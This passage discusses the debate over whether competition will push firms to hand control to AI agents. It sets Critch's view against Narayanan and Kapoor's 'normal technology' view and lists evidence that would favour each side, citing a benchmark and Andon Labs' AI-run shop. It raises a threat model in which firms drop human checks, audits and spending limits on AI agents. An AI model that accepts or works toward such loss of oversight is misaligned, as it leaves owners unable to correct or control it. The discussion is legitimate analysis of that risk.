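According to a participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change Narayanan's assessment. This doesn't seem to have happened, since the best agents in EverydayBench passed only slightly more than half of their everyday digital tasks. But even an excellent assistant would show only that agents are capable, not that firms have to give up control to them.

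Critch's case would be stronger if AI-run businesses covered all their own costs for two years and their owners used the profits to open more of them. It would be much stronger if rival firms then dropped human checks and lost business whenever they brought those checks back.

The sceptics' case would be stronger if Andon Labs put several generations of better models in charge of the same shop and its losses stayed the same. Competent agents could provide even better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor if the firms they ran became profitable, kept their audits and spending limits, and lost no customers to firms without those checks. Competition would then not be forcing owners to give up control.
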